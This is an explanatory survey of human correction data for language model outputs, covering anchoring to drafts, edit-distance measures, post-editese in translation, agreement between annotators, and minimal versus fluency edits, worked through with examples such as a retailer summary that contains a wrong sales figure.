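# Anchoring, minimal edits and editor style in human corrections of model outputs

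## What correction data is and how it is collected

Correction data is a record of what people change, or say should change, in text that a language model has written. The developer keeps each output together with the person's edited version or written criticism. Developers want these records because training on large amounts of text does not by itself teach a model which answers people find useful or true. One common way to teach this is to have people judge the model's answers. Many of those judgments are only a score or a choice between two answers, but a correction can show where the fault lies and what should replace it.

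Translators who repair machine translations, doctors who edit machine-written notes and annotators paid to improve chatbot answers all start from an existing text and tend to keep much of it. They fix obvious errors, miss errors they could find only by looking something up, and bring in their own taste and knowledge. A model trained on their corrections can learn these habits along with the repairs.

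### A summary with one wrong word

Suppose that a model has to summarise a retailer's quarterly report, and produces this draft of about 100 tokens (the words and pieces of words in which a model reads and writes):

> The retailer published its third-quarter results on Tuesday. Sales rose 12% from the same quarter a year earlier. The company opened nine stores and closed two. Operating costs were broadly flat. The finance chief, who joined in March, said the company would keep to its full-year plan. The board left the dividend unchanged and confirmed that it will publish its next results in February.

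The phrases "made the opening of", "at a level that was" and "is going to be continuing to" are clumsy. They are surface errors, which any attentive reader can see in the text itself. The summary also says that sales "rose", but according to the report they fell by 12%. This is a substantive error, a fault of fact, reasoning, meaning or omission that a reader can find only by checking the text against a source, a rule or outside knowledge.

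Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) give a compact notation for such cases in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, which studies how a model can learn from the changes users make in writing and coding assistants. The prompt, including any accompanying material, is x (here, the report and the request for a summary). The draft is y, and the user's corrected text is y'. Misra and colleagues treat y' as a draw from an unknown distribution q(y' | x, y), so the corrected text depends on the draft as well as the prompt. If the user changes nothing, y' = y, which they call an empty edit.

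One more text belongs in the picture, although nobody ever sees it. The unanchored answer, y*, is what the same person would have written, with full care, without seeing the draft. Someone who had only the retailer's report might well have opened with the fall in sales and left out when the finance chief joined. Anchoring is the pull of the draft on the corrected text, so that y' lies closer to y than y* does. An editor who has read y cannot unread it, so researchers have to estimate y* by other means, for instance from what comparable people write from scratch. (The symbol varies in the literature. For Misra and colleagues, y* is the best possible response; some translation researchers write y* for the corrected text itself.)

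Undercorrection leaves an error in the draft, and overcorrection, or over-editing, changes something that was already right. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) gives an example of each from a study in which ten people, most of them translation students, worked on German machine translations of English TED talks. In one, the machine turned the software name "cadnano" into "Caboano", and the wrong name stayed in the corrected text. In the other, the machine chose the wrong German adjective for a "thick" forest. The editor fixed the adjective but also replaced the plain verb "was" with a longer phrase of the same meaning. A minimal edit, the smallest change that removes the fault an annotator has noticed, would have changed only the adjective.

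### Five forms of feedback

In a scalar rating, the annotator reads a prompt and an output and gives the output a single number for quality. *HelpSteer2* (2024) is a dataset for training reward models, which learn to predict human judgments so that they can score new outputs automatically. About 1,000 annotators rated responses for the dataset on a five-point scale for qualities such as helpfulness. They rated two responses to each prompt, one after the other. The project then dropped about a tenth of the samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points.

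In a comparison, an annotator sees two or more outputs and judges which is better, and often also rates how much better it is. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators for Meta's Llama 3 models could rate their preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better.

In error marking, the annotator highlights the wrong words without replacing them, which labels each word as right or wrong. Kreutzer and colleagues showed participants English sentences with their German translations and asked them to mark the errors in some translations and correct others. Marking was much faster. Because participants could only highlight words already in the translation, they could not mark omissions or wrong word order. Translation evaluators also use a more detailed scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which each marked span gets an error type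 and a severity. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) ask annotators to mark the spans they like and dislike in a language model's output and to say why. The model then rewrites the disliked spans from left to right, and each step yields a pair of texts, before and after.

*Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (Ki and Carpuat, 2024) includes an example that shows how much information is lost when feedback is reduced to a score. The English sentence "The newer items are bagged only" was translated into a German sentence about new items that come only with luggage. The feedback can be given as a score of 85 out of 100 or as a marking that identifies a major mistranslation at "mit Gepäck versehen". Scores of this kind are calculated from the markings with fixed weights,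 but the phrase about luggage can't be recovered from the score.

A critique is a written comment on what is wrong with a draft, with or without a proposed fix. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, treats critiquing and refining as separate tasks. In the critique task, a person or model reads a question and an answer and writes a critique. In "conditional refinement", they also read a critique and write a new answer; "direct refinement" skips the critique. In one example, about a story set in the game Minecraft, the draft places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the refined answer names the game and keeps almost everything else word for word. Saunders and colleagues released tens of thousands of human-written critiques, refinements and related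 judgments.

When editing, an annotator sees the prompt and the draft, changes the draft directly, and returns a complete text. Translators call this post-editing and the resulting text a post-edit. An edit doesn't include the annotator's reasons unless the collector asks for them.

The five forms might look like this for the retailer's summary. The comparison uses a hypothetical second draft that has the right sales figure but rougher prose.

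| Form | After a quick read | After a check against the report |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar rating | 4 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |
| Comparison | First draft slightly better | Second draft significantly better |
| Error marking | Highlights on the three clumsy phrases | The same, and one on "rose" |
| Critique | "Clear and complete, but wordy in places." | "Sales fell 12%; the summary has them rising. Also wordy." |
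| Edit | A smoother text in which sales still rose 12% | A smoother text in which sales fell 12% |

The wrong figure can go unnoticed in every row. But the hurried editor returns a finished text that repeats it, and readers can't tell which sentences the editor checked and which the editor merely left unchanged.

### Measuring how much an editor changed

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. This version, called the Levenshtein distance, can count letters, words or tokens. Misra and colleagues count pieces of words and treat a larger distance as a sign of a worse draft, because the user had to change more. An edit rate is the distance divided by the length of the text.

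The hurried editor of the retailer's summary makes 15 word edits. Replacing "made the opening of" with "opened" takes four, deleting "at a level that was" takes five, and replacing "is going to be continuing to" with "will" takes six. The draft has 83 words, so the edit rate is 18%. A careful editor who makes the same repairs and also changes "rose" to "fell" makes one more edit, for a rate of 19%. The edit distance measures how much text changed, so it barely reflects the one change that matters to a reader of the accounts. An empty edit is just as ambiguous, because the distance is zero whether the draft was perfect or the user never read it.

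Published rates also use different formulas. Translation Edit Rate, one of the measures that Ki and Carpuat report, divides the number of edits by the length of the reference text, the version that the output has to match. With the hurried editor's 70-word result as the reference, the same 15 edits come to 21%. The measure can also be used to test where a corrected text came from. *StalePO* (2026) uses it to compare human post-edits of English–Hindi machine translations with the older system's draft that the editors had worked from and with a newer model's output. The averages were 0.43 and 0.52 respectively, so the post-edits were closer to the draft that the editors had started from.

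### How projects collect corrections

For Llama 3, correction was an optional step after comparison. Annotators conversed with the models and at each turn saw two responses, sampled from two different models. They chose one and rated how strongly they preferred it. They could then improve the chosen response by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and letting it revise its own text. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, some of the preference data therefore has three responses, ranked edited first, chosen second and rejected third, and Meta trained its reward model on that ranking. An "edited" response may be in the annotator's words or the model's, and the ranking is correct only if the edit improved the response.

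*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA had separate groups of people comment on responses and edit them. For each response, three to five annotators each wrote a comment of 2 to 10 sentences, which had to open with a verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The team kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most and passed them to the editors, who revised the response and summarised their changes. More than 7,000 annotators took part. The released data contains 81,642 responses with comments and 14,461 original responses with an edited version.

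Editors on *HelpSteer3* had to make only the changes the comments called for. Some also changed what they themselves thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues classed these as bad edits, had the tasks redone, and used the rejected versions to train a model to tell good edits from bad. The corrected text is therefore supposed to reflect the commenters' judgment of the draft more than the editor's. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of comparisons, later reused the same prompts and responses, so the same outputs now have more than one kind of judgment.

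Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) built *Beemo* to test programs that detect machine-written text, and they gave editors unusually explicit instructions. Twenty-five experienced editors revised responses from ten open models, and two lead editors checked their submissions. Each editor had to read the prompt and response, judge whether the response was relevant, check facts where necessary, edit for accuracy and style, and proofread. The guidelines recommended changing between 20% and 40% of the response, but the average across the 2,187 edited texts was 70%, as measured by a standard text-matching tool. Editors reported that the range was hard to keep to and that rewriting a whole section often worked better than patching it. Artemova and colleagues found that the core content of the model's response stayed the same even at high edit rates, so a high edit rate is poor evidence that an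 editor was not anchored by the draft.

Both projects also excluded the best and worst drafts. *HelpSteer3* did not send editors the responses that most annotators had found perfectly helpful or not helpful at all, and *Beemo* discarded drafts that needed no edits or too many. Both datasets therefore contain corrections of middling drafts, and neither can show what editors do with a draft that should be thrown away.

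In a newer design, the human writes only the critique and the model does the rewriting. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, had a model draft detailed video captions. Annotators with experience in film, motion design or games critiqued the drafts, noting what was wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model used the critiques to rewrite the captions. If a new caption was still wrong, the annotator revised the critique rather than the caption. This produced about 20,000 triplets of draft, critique and corrected caption, covering about 4,000 videos.

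Translation has the longest record of human corrections, with collections of post-edits that predate neural translation. *LangMark* (2025) contains more than 200,000 triplets of English source, machine translation and human post-edit, in seven target languages. Much of what researchers know about correction comes from this field, and it applies to chatbots with a caveat. A post-editor can see the source sentence, which largely determines what the output should mean. Someone who corrects a chatbot's answer to an open question may have to find a source first, so findings from translation probably overstate how easy substantive errors are to catch elsewhere.

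Deployed products generate corrections without an annotation project because users fix drafts they need for their own work. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 patient encounters from 2023 to 2026 in which clinicians had edited machine-drafted notes, often adding facts the model had never received. Unlike hired annotators, such users have a stake in the result, but they edit for their immediate purpose and do not have to explain their changes to the developer.

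Developers can use this material to train a model to imitate y', to train it to prefer y' to y, or to train a separate critic or editor model that comments on drafts or repairs them. *CAPO* (2025) uses the second method for translations, treating the post-edit as preferred and the raw machine output as dispreferred. A pair built from the hurried edit of the retailer's summary would favour "opened" over "made the opening of" but give no direct signal about the sales figure, because the 12% rise appears in both texts.

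## How the draft pulls the corrected text towards itself

The hurried editor who left in the statement that the retailer's sales rose may have run out of time. But people stay close to a starting point even when they have good reason to move away from it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this tendency anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% in groups that saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% in groups that saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

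### Adjustment, priming and trust

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the result to insufficient adjustment. People start from the value they are given, move in the direction that seems right, and stop too early. An editor who works this way changes the draft only until it looks acceptable, even if they would have written something quite different from scratch.

Once someone has read a phrase, it comes to mind more readily than its alternatives, an effect psychologists call priming. An editor might therefore delete a whole sentence and still reuse its vocabulary in the replacement. Separately from this effect on wording, a draft may also change what the editor thinks about the subject. Trust in automation reduces checking. An editor who believes that the system is usually right sees little point in opening the source, and accepts a figure that they would have looked up in a colleague's work.

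These causes call for different remedies. More time should reduce early stopping, hiding the draft should reduce priming, and frank information about error rates should reduce misplaced trust. But it is seldom clear from a corrected text which cause was at work. Unlike a wheel of fortune, a draft also usually carries information, so staying close to it is not a fault in itself. An editor who is unsure of a point, and knows that the model gets such points right nine times in ten, is right to keep the model's answer.

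### A simple model of the pull

One equation describes the result, whatever the cause. Suppose that we describe each text by features we can measure, such as its length, the number of facts in it or the share of rare words. Then

y' = y + λ(y* − y), with λ between 0 and 1.

Here λ is the fraction of the distance from the draft to the unanchored answer that the editor covers. At λ = 0 the editor returns the draft unchanged, and at λ = 1 the draft has no influence. The remaining distance is y* − y' = (1 − λ)(y* − y), so for a given λ, if the draft is twice as far from the unanchored answer, the corrected text is too.

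The draft of the retailer's summary had 83 words, and the hurried editor's version had 70. If the same editor would have written 50 words unaided, then λ = (83 − 70) / (83 − 50) = 13/33, or about 0.39. The draft gives the change in sales as +12, but the correct figure is −12. The hurried editor leaves +12, so λ = 0, while the careful editor corrects it to −12, so λ = 1. One editor can therefore have a different λ for each feature of the same text. For a single fact that is either right or wrong, λ can only be 0 or 1. Across many drafts, λ is the share of such errors that editors fix, so fixing 60 wrong figures out of 100 gives a λ of 0.6.

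The model is only a description. In practice, the average of other people's unaided work has to be used in place of y*. Editors also sometimes overshoot y*, which gives a λ above 1, or make changes that move the text neither towards y* nor away from it.

### Three gold standards for the same sentences

Grammatical annotation offers a cleaner test of anchoring than prose, because each word has a limited set of possible labels and annotators can settle most cases using written guidelines. A parser is a program that links each word in a sentence to its head, the word it depends on. In "The retailer published its results", the head of "results" is "published". Researchers score parsers against a gold standard, a reference annotation that they treat as correct. Many projects have made their gold standards by asking people to correct a parser's output. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*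 (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested how this practice affects the standard.

Their five annotators were MIT students, three majoring in linguistics and two in engineering with a minor in linguistics. All had two months of training and five months of annotation experience, during which each annotated about 800 sentences and reviewed about as many. The test material was 360 sentences (6,979 tokens) from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned the annotators to five roles. One annotated the sentence from scratch, another reviewed that annotation, a third reviewed the output of the Turbo parser, a fourth reviewed the output of the RBG parser, and the fifth served as judge. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the annotation.

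This gave three gold standards for the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of words whose head each parser got right under each standard.

| Standard made by reviewing | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 87.29 | 87.19 |
| Turbo's output | 91.86 | 89.16 |
| RBG's output | 88.65 | 91.22 |

The Turbo parser gets 12.71% of heads wrong against the human-based standard, but only 8.14% wrong against the standard that reviewers made by correcting its output. The second figure is the share of heads that the reviewers changed. The parser's output is the same in both comparisons, yet it has 36% fewer apparent errors in the second (a drop of 4.57 points from 12.71).

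Part of this gain is specific to the parser that supplied the draft. Turbo leads RBG by 2.7 points on the standard made from Turbo's output, and RBG leads Turbo by 2.6 points on the standard made from RBG's. On the human-based standard they are level. A developer who used either parser-based standard to choose between them would therefore pick the parser whose output the annotators had corrected.

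The two parsers share the rest of the gain. RBG's score rises from 87.19 to 89.16 on the Turbo-based standard, although those reviewers never saw RBG's output. Both parsers were trained on the same annotated sentences and make many of the same choices, so when a reviewer leaves Turbo's choice unchanged, it often matches RBG's too.

To test whether the human-based standard was better or merely different, Berzak and colleagues had judges rank the answers wherever the standards disagreed, in random order and without their sources. For heads, judges preferred the human-based answer to the Turbo-based one in 64% of 444 disagreements, and to the RBG-based one in 61% of 435. The preference was strongest, at 78% to 79%, where a reviewer had approved a head that only one of the parsers had chosen. Where both parsers had made the same choice and the reviewer had let it stand, the preference fell to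 58% for heads, which was still statistically significant, and to 52% for parts of speech and grammatical relation labels, which chance could easily produce.

The harm therefore came mostly from the quirks of a single system. It cannot have depended on special trust in machines, because the reviewers did not know where the drafts came from. A better explanation is that they stopped checking early or deferred to whatever was already on the page. The human-based standard may be anchored too. It also began as a person's draft, and its reviewers left 97% of the heads unchanged, so the experiment compares one human anchor with two machine ones.

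The warning about evaluation applies almost unchanged to language models. A company that builds its reference answers by correcting its own model's outputs should expect that model to score too high on them and rival models to score too low. The *StalePO* comparison of old and new drafts is consistent with this. The 36% figure does not apply to language models, because it comes from 2016 parsers and from labels with a mostly fixed right answer. A prose answer can differ in many ways from what an editor would have written without being wrong.

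### Traces of the draft in running text

Translation scholars have looked for the same pull in prose. They use the term "post-editese" for its hypothetical result, features that distinguish post-edited translations from those people wrote from scratch. In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) compared human translations, post-edits and raw machine output in three datasets of news and subtitles.

Toral measures lexical variety by dividing the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. Post-edits scored between 1.2% and 4.8% lower than human translations in all six comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Raw machine output scored lower than the post-edits each time. Toral suggests that translation systems favour the most common translation of a word, and that post-editors restore only some of the lost variety because the draft primes them.

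The λ model gives a rough measure of this. In the English–German subtitles, machine output was 10.9% less varied than human translation and the post-edits were 3.9% less varied, so the editors closed 7.1 points of the 10.9-point gap and λ is about 0.65. The same calculation gives values from 0.30 to 0.81 for the other comparisons in which Toral's machine output came from the systems that supplied the drafts. The individual figures are not very reliable. The subtitle translators who worked from scratch were not necessarily professionals, while the post-editors were. In one of the news datasets, the human translators had worked from Czech originals, while the machine systems had worked from a translation of them.

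The results for the other measures are less consistent. Lexical density, the share of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) among all words, was 0.5% to 4.3% lower in the post-edits than in the human translations in every comparison. But in three of the six comparisons, the post-edits were even less dense than the raw machine output. Anchoring cannot explain that, because it would put the corrected text somewhere between the draft and the human translation. Something else about the task, or about the people who did it, must have contributed.

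Interference is the carry-over of source-language habits into a translation. Toral measured it partly by length, reasoning that a machine keeps close to the length of the source, while a person translating from scratch need not. Post-edits of news stayed closer to the source's length than human translations did, but post-edits of English–French subtitles did not. A second test used sequences of parts of speech. It took a translation's perplexity, which measures how badly a statistical model predicts a sequence, under a model of the source language and subtracted its perplexity under a model of the target language. A low result means that the translation's grammar resembles that of the source language. Overall, Toral found more interference in post-edits than in human translations.

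Post-edits of neural translations were less varied than post-edits of older statistical translations. For German, variety was 4.2% below human level with neural drafts and 3.5% below with statistical ones. For French, the figures were 1.9% and 0.7%. The neural drafts were better and needed fewer edits. Editors have less reason to change a good draft, so more of its vocabulary survives.

Later work mostly supports the finding on vocabulary. Volkart and Bouillon (2024), in *Post-editors as Gatekeepers of Lexical and Syntactic Diversity*, studied real jobs from the language services of the European Investment Bank, a sports organisation and an insurance company. They measured how varied the translations of each source word were, using entropy:

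H(s) = −Σ p(s→t) log₂ p(s→t),

where p(s→t) is the share of cases in which the source word s became t. A word that translators render in two ways equally often scores 1, and if they choose one of the two nine times in ten it scores 0.47. For the English word "also" at the bank, human translators scored 1.27 and post-editors 1.02. Over all content words, post-edits were almost 8% less varied in two of the three datasets. In the bank's the drop was 1.5%, too small to be statistically significant. Raw output from the system DeepL, which Volkart and Bouillon generated afterwards for comparison, was more than 20% less varied than human translation, so the editors must have contributed a good deal.

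Their results on sentence structure were mixed. The grammatical trees of post-edits stayed somewhat closer to the source than those of human translations in all three datasets, though not significantly at the bank. But the bank's post-editors reordered groups of words more than its translators did. The post-edits and the human translations came from different source texts, which may explain some of these differences.

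Schumacher's *Exploration des répercussions de la TA neuronale sur la langue cible* avoided that problem by giving translation students the same three short English texts to translate into French or to post-edit. In the second of two experiments, variety was 0.39 for the human translations and 0.37 for the post-edits, on a measure that allows for text length. Word groups changed order 1,397 times in 200 sentences of human translation, compared with 1,133 in post-edits of DeepL and 998 in post-edits of Google's system. Lexical density and sentence length hardly differed. Schumacher suspects this has to do with the participants being students, and cites Castilho and Resende's 2022 work on literary translation, which also found no difference in density for one of its two extracts from novels.

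In an earlier pilot experiment, the amount of editing depended heavily on the individual editor. Castilho, Resende and Mitkov (2019), in *What Influences the Features of Post-Editese?*, had two professionals and two students post-edit newspaper texts and part of *Alice in Wonderland* in Brazilian Portuguese. In each pair, one person edited lightly and the other fully. Both light editors had edit rates below 2%, while the student who edited fully had a rate of 9% and the professional who did so had a rate of 25%.

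Portuguese often omits subject pronouns where English needs them, and machine translations tend to keep them. On a scale where a higher score means that fewer of the English pronouns remain, the human translation of the news texts scored 0.61 and the machine translation 0.49. The light editors and the full-editing student all scored between 0.48 and 0.50, while the full-editing professional scored 0.67, higher than the human translation. Lexical variety in the news texts contradicts Toral's pattern, since the human translation was the least varied version (0.47), but the four post-edits still matched the machine draft (all 0.49). With one editor in each condition and no significance tests, these results are closer to case studies than to a measurement, but they suggest that anchoring makes a text resemble the draft, and that whether this makes the text poorer depends on the draft.

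Post-editese is also hard to detect. According to Toral, Farrell found in 2018 that post-edited Wikipedia texts in Italian overused some solutions common in machine translation, but contained about as many errors as human translations. In 2017, Daems and colleagues asked translation students to pick out post-edited news articles and also trained a classifier on 55 features of the text. Neither the students nor the classifier could tell post-edits from human translations. The differences in vocabulary are averages over many sentences, so a single corrected text may not show them.

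Most of these drafts came from dedicated translation systems. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) instead examines language models' Italian translations of an excerpt from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*. The researchers counted words that an Italian lexicon links to emotions. These made up 31.4% of the draft by Mistral, the weakest of three models, 32.4% of its post-edited version and 33.3% of a published human translation. The professional editors therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the draft and the human translation. But the average strength of the emotional words fell when they edited Mistral's draft, and the researchers suggest that repairing its errors left the editors less attention for the author's voice.

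A poor draft affects some editors more than others. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares systems on specialised texts. Translators who started from the weak output of one system, eTranslation, produced post-edits with fairly low scores, while experts in natural language processing did not. People who know the subject may rely less on the draft to decide what the text should say.

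### When a draft does no measurable harm

In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022) compared correcting a parser's grammatical annotation of Czech with annotating from scratch, and found no loss of accuracy in the corrected versions. Such a loss would be expected if editors inherited errors from drafts. Four annotators worked on eight sets of 1,250 words each. For each set, two corrected the parser's output and two annotated from scratch. They swapped roles from set to set, so nobody saw the same text twice.

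Annotators chose the right head for 96.5% of words both when they corrected the parser's draft and when they started from nothing. When the grammatical label also had to be right, they scored 95.0% with the draft and 94.5% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. The four annotators needed a total of 471 minutes with the draft and 801 without it. They also agreed with each other more when they used the draft, which Mikulová and colleagues attribute to the parser's influence on their judgment.

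This is good evidence, with one gap. The researchers settled the correct answer only where the four annotations of a sentence differed, so an error that all four annotators made would count as correct. Two of the annotators worked from scratch, which limits this risk, because an error that came only from the parser would have made their annotations differ from the other two.

The conflict with Berzak and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. In their experiment, the human-based and Turbo-based standards disagreed on 444 heads, and judges preferred the human-based head in 284 cases and the Turbo-based head in 160. The net loss is 124 heads in 6,979 tokens, or 1.8%. Turbo got about 13% of heads wrong, while the Czech parser got about 7% wrong in earlier tests and somewhat more in the experiment itself. Because the Czech annotators had fewer errors to inherit, their loss might be around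 one percentage point, and each of the Czech accuracy figures is uncertain by about half a point. A loss of that size could easily have escaped notice. It could also have been cancelled out, because people who annotate from scratch get tired and make slips that a good draft prevents. The unanchored answer y* assumes full care, which people working unaided often don't manage.

There is also evidence that editors do not simply accept drafts. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) examined revisions of translations from English into 54 target languages and regional variants. Post-editors changed 42.8% of segments overall, and 52.2% of those that passed an automatic quality filter. Of the changed segments that passed the filter, 44% became less literal, 29% became more literal, and the rest hardly changed in literalness.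 Editors were also more likely to change a segment if its draft was literal, which suggests that they notice overly literal translations and revise them.

That tendency is very weak, though. The correlation between literalness and revision is 0.03, so literalness accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in which segments editors changed. The drafts in this dataset were also translations by people, and an editor may treat a colleague's sentence differently from a machine's. Even editors who change a draft often can be anchored to it, as the *Beemo* texts showed, and Marmonier and colleagues had no unaided versions by the same editors for comparison.

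### Why agreement between editors can mislead

Treating agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, as projects often do, is risky when they share a draft. Under the λ model, if two editors would write summaries of 40 and 60 words unaided but both work from the 83-word draft with λ = 0.4, the first returns 83 − 0.4 × 43 = 65.8 words and the second 83 − 0.4 × 23 = 73.8 words. Their disagreement shrinks from 20 words to 8, but each ends up further from their own best answer. In general, when editors share both a draft and a λ, the gap between their corrected texts is λ times the gap between their unanchored answers. At λ = 0 both return the draft unchanged, so they agree perfectly even if neither has read it.

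Averaging the versions of several editors evens out their personal differences but does not remove the pull of the draft, which is common to all of them.

In 1993, the team behind the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English, compared tagging parts of speech from scratch with correcting a program's tags. Annotators agreed on 92.8% of tags when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected the program's. The team treated the higher agreement as an advantage of correction. Berzak and colleagues point out that some of that agreement may be spurious, because two people who both accept a doubtful tag agree without having judged it independently. A shared draft can also produce spurious disagreement when it sways only one annotator.

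They therefore measured agreement with no program involved. Two people annotated each of 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of the results. Agreement on part-of-speech tags was 94.8% before the review and 95.7% after it. Taggers of the time scored more than 97% against the Penn Treebank, so they agreed with the treebank more often than trained people agreed with each other. Such a score is weak evidence of how well a program handles the language, and it may partly reflect how people made the treebank.

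### Remedies

Berzak and colleagues used the simplest safeguard against careless acceptance, which is to make annotators approve each item. Every line of the review file ended in a marker that the reviewer had to either delete to approve the annotation or follow with a correction. The bias still appeared, even though the annotators were experienced and knew the guidelines well. No group worked without the marker, so we don't know whether the bias would have been stronger without it. But the result does show that people can deliberately approve an item without judging it independently. An "approve" button beside each paragraph of a chatbot's answer is unlikely to work better.

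Giving the editor several different drafts is more promising, because a disagreement between them shows where to look. Berzak and colleagues proposed that annotators review only the words on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. Their two parsers agreed on both head and label for 87% of words, so about one word in eight would be annotated unaided. They did not test the scheme. It also offers no protection against errors that the systems share, and for heads the judges still preferred the human-based answer where both parsers agreed. If two language models summarise the retailer's report and only one summary has sales rising, the editor will check the figure, but if both models misread the same table, their agreement will falsely reassure the editor.

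An editor could also read the source first, and perhaps note down its main points, before reading the draft. Someone who has already written "sales down 12%" can check the summary against that note without first having to suspect a fluent sentence. This seems sensible, but none of the experiments above varied the order in which people saw the source and the draft, so its effect on anchoring is an open question.

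The closest tested measure is to put independent evidence next to the draft. In some conditions, Mikulová and colleagues gave annotators a separate manual analysis of the same sentence's meaning, automatic consistency checks, or both. For people correcting the parser's output, accuracy on heads and labels rose from 95.0% to 96.5% with the manual analysis and to 96.6% with both aids. The checks alone made no clear difference. People who worked from scratch gained more from having both aids, rising from 94.5% to 96.8%, so the benefit probably comes from better information and not from a specific effect on anchoring. For a summary, the equivalent would be to show the relevant passage of the report beside each claim.

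A project can also measure the draft's pull in its own data. For each prompt in a random sample, some annotators correct the draft and others write an answer without it. A few hundred items are affordable, but a whole dataset would be expensive, since working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long in the Czech experiment.

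## Why edits stay small: instructions and effort

An editor may know what they would rather have written and still change only a few words of a draft, because they were told to keep changes small or because a larger repair was too much work. The λ model gives the same low value in each case, but the remedies differ. A project can rewrite its guidelines to address the first cause or pay for more editing time to address the second, but neither helps much if the editor can no longer imagine a different answer.

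### Minimal and fluency edits

The effect of instructions is easiest to see in grammatical error correction, where people and programs correct sentences by language learners. For researchers in this field, a minimal edit need only make a sentence grammatical, while a fluency edit makes it read as if a native speaker had written it. Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017), in *JFLEG*, correct one sentence both ways:

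- The learner wrote: "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it."
- The minimal correction reads: "They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it."
- The fluent correction reads: "They just create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it."

Not counting the capital letter, the minimal version has four word edits: "create" for "creat", an added "an", "so" for "such", and "dragged" for "drag". Each fixes a grammar or spelling mistake, but the sentence still sounds odd. The fluency version has six edits. It changes "well" to an adjective and moves it, and it replaces "drag" with "compelled", which is partly a guess about what the learner meant.

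Translators have a similar pair of standards. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025) defines light post-editing as making only the changes needed for comprehension, and full post-editing as also producing correct grammar and a normal style. The two light editors in the Brazilian Portuguese pilot by Castilho and colleagues were therefore doing what the task required when they changed almost nothing.

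Most collections of corrected learner English follow the minimal standard, according to *Grammatical Error Correction*, a survey by Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2023). They add that minimal and fluent corrections are hard to separate, because a fluent correction has to include the minimal ones. People even disagree about whether a sentence contains an error. For *YACLC* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2021), a collection of learner Chinese, ten annotators judged whether each of 32,124 sentences was grammatical, and their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

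### What happens when only the instruction changes

In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues (2016) had three experts and 14 screened crowdworkers correct the same 1,312 learner sentences under both a minimal-edit and a fluency standard. Each sentence received two corrections of each kind from each group. For minimal edits, participants were told to make the fewest changes that would leave the sentence grammatical, and for fluency edits, to make whatever changes it needed to sound native.

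Both groups made about two changes per sentence under the minimal instruction. Under the fluency instruction, the experts made about four and the crowdworkers about seven. The sentences were the same, so the wording of the task alone roughly doubled the experts' edits and more than tripled the crowdworkers'. The experts were authors of the study and knew its purpose, but the crowdworkers showed the same pattern.

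The smaller edits produced more agreement. Two experts gave identical corrections for 38.7% of sentences under the minimal instruction and 15.3% under the fluency one. In about half of the identical cases, neither expert had changed the sentence. A project that selects its guidelines for high agreement will therefore tend to choose ones that favor small edits, whether or not small edits suit its purpose.

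Judges preferred the fluency edits when they ranked corrections of 300 sentences by grammaticality and faithfulness to the original meaning. The researchers converted the rankings to a common scale, on which the uncorrected sentences scored −2.9, the experts' minimal edits 0.3 and their fluency edits 1.2. Minimal edits achieved more than three quarters of the improvement that fluency edits did, with about half the changes. They are therefore a good choice when the aim is an acceptable sentence, but not when it is to show a model what good writing looks like.

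Editors who were free to rewrite could change the meaning of a sentence. One learner had written that a genetic disorder may or may not be a hereditary disease. A crowdworker turned this into a sentence about genetic factors that may show themselves as disease or "simply be carried", which is better English but makes a different claim. The minimal-edit standard exists partly to prevent this kind of overcorrection.

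Sakaguchi and colleagues also suspect that error codes keep edits small. The original correctors of these sentences had to assign each change to a category such as verb tense or noun number, which is easy for a wrong word ending but awkward for a rewritten clause. Their corrections contained fewer changes than the fluency edits but more than the uncoded minimal edits, so the codes must have restricted them less than a plain request for the smallest change would have. Many feedback projects require editors to itemise or justify their changes, which might also keep edits small.

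### Small edits under an instruction to be fluent

*JFLEG* is a collection of fluency corrections, but most of its edits are small. Fifty crowdworkers corrected 1,511 sentences from English proficiency tests, producing four corrections of each sentence. Napoles and colleagues examined 100 pairs of original and corrected sentences. They called an edit minimal if it changed one or two words to fix an immediate error, and a fluency edit if it reordered or rewrote a clause. Of the corrections, 69% contained at least one minimal edit, 25% a fluency edit, and 17% both, so about half contained only minimal edits.

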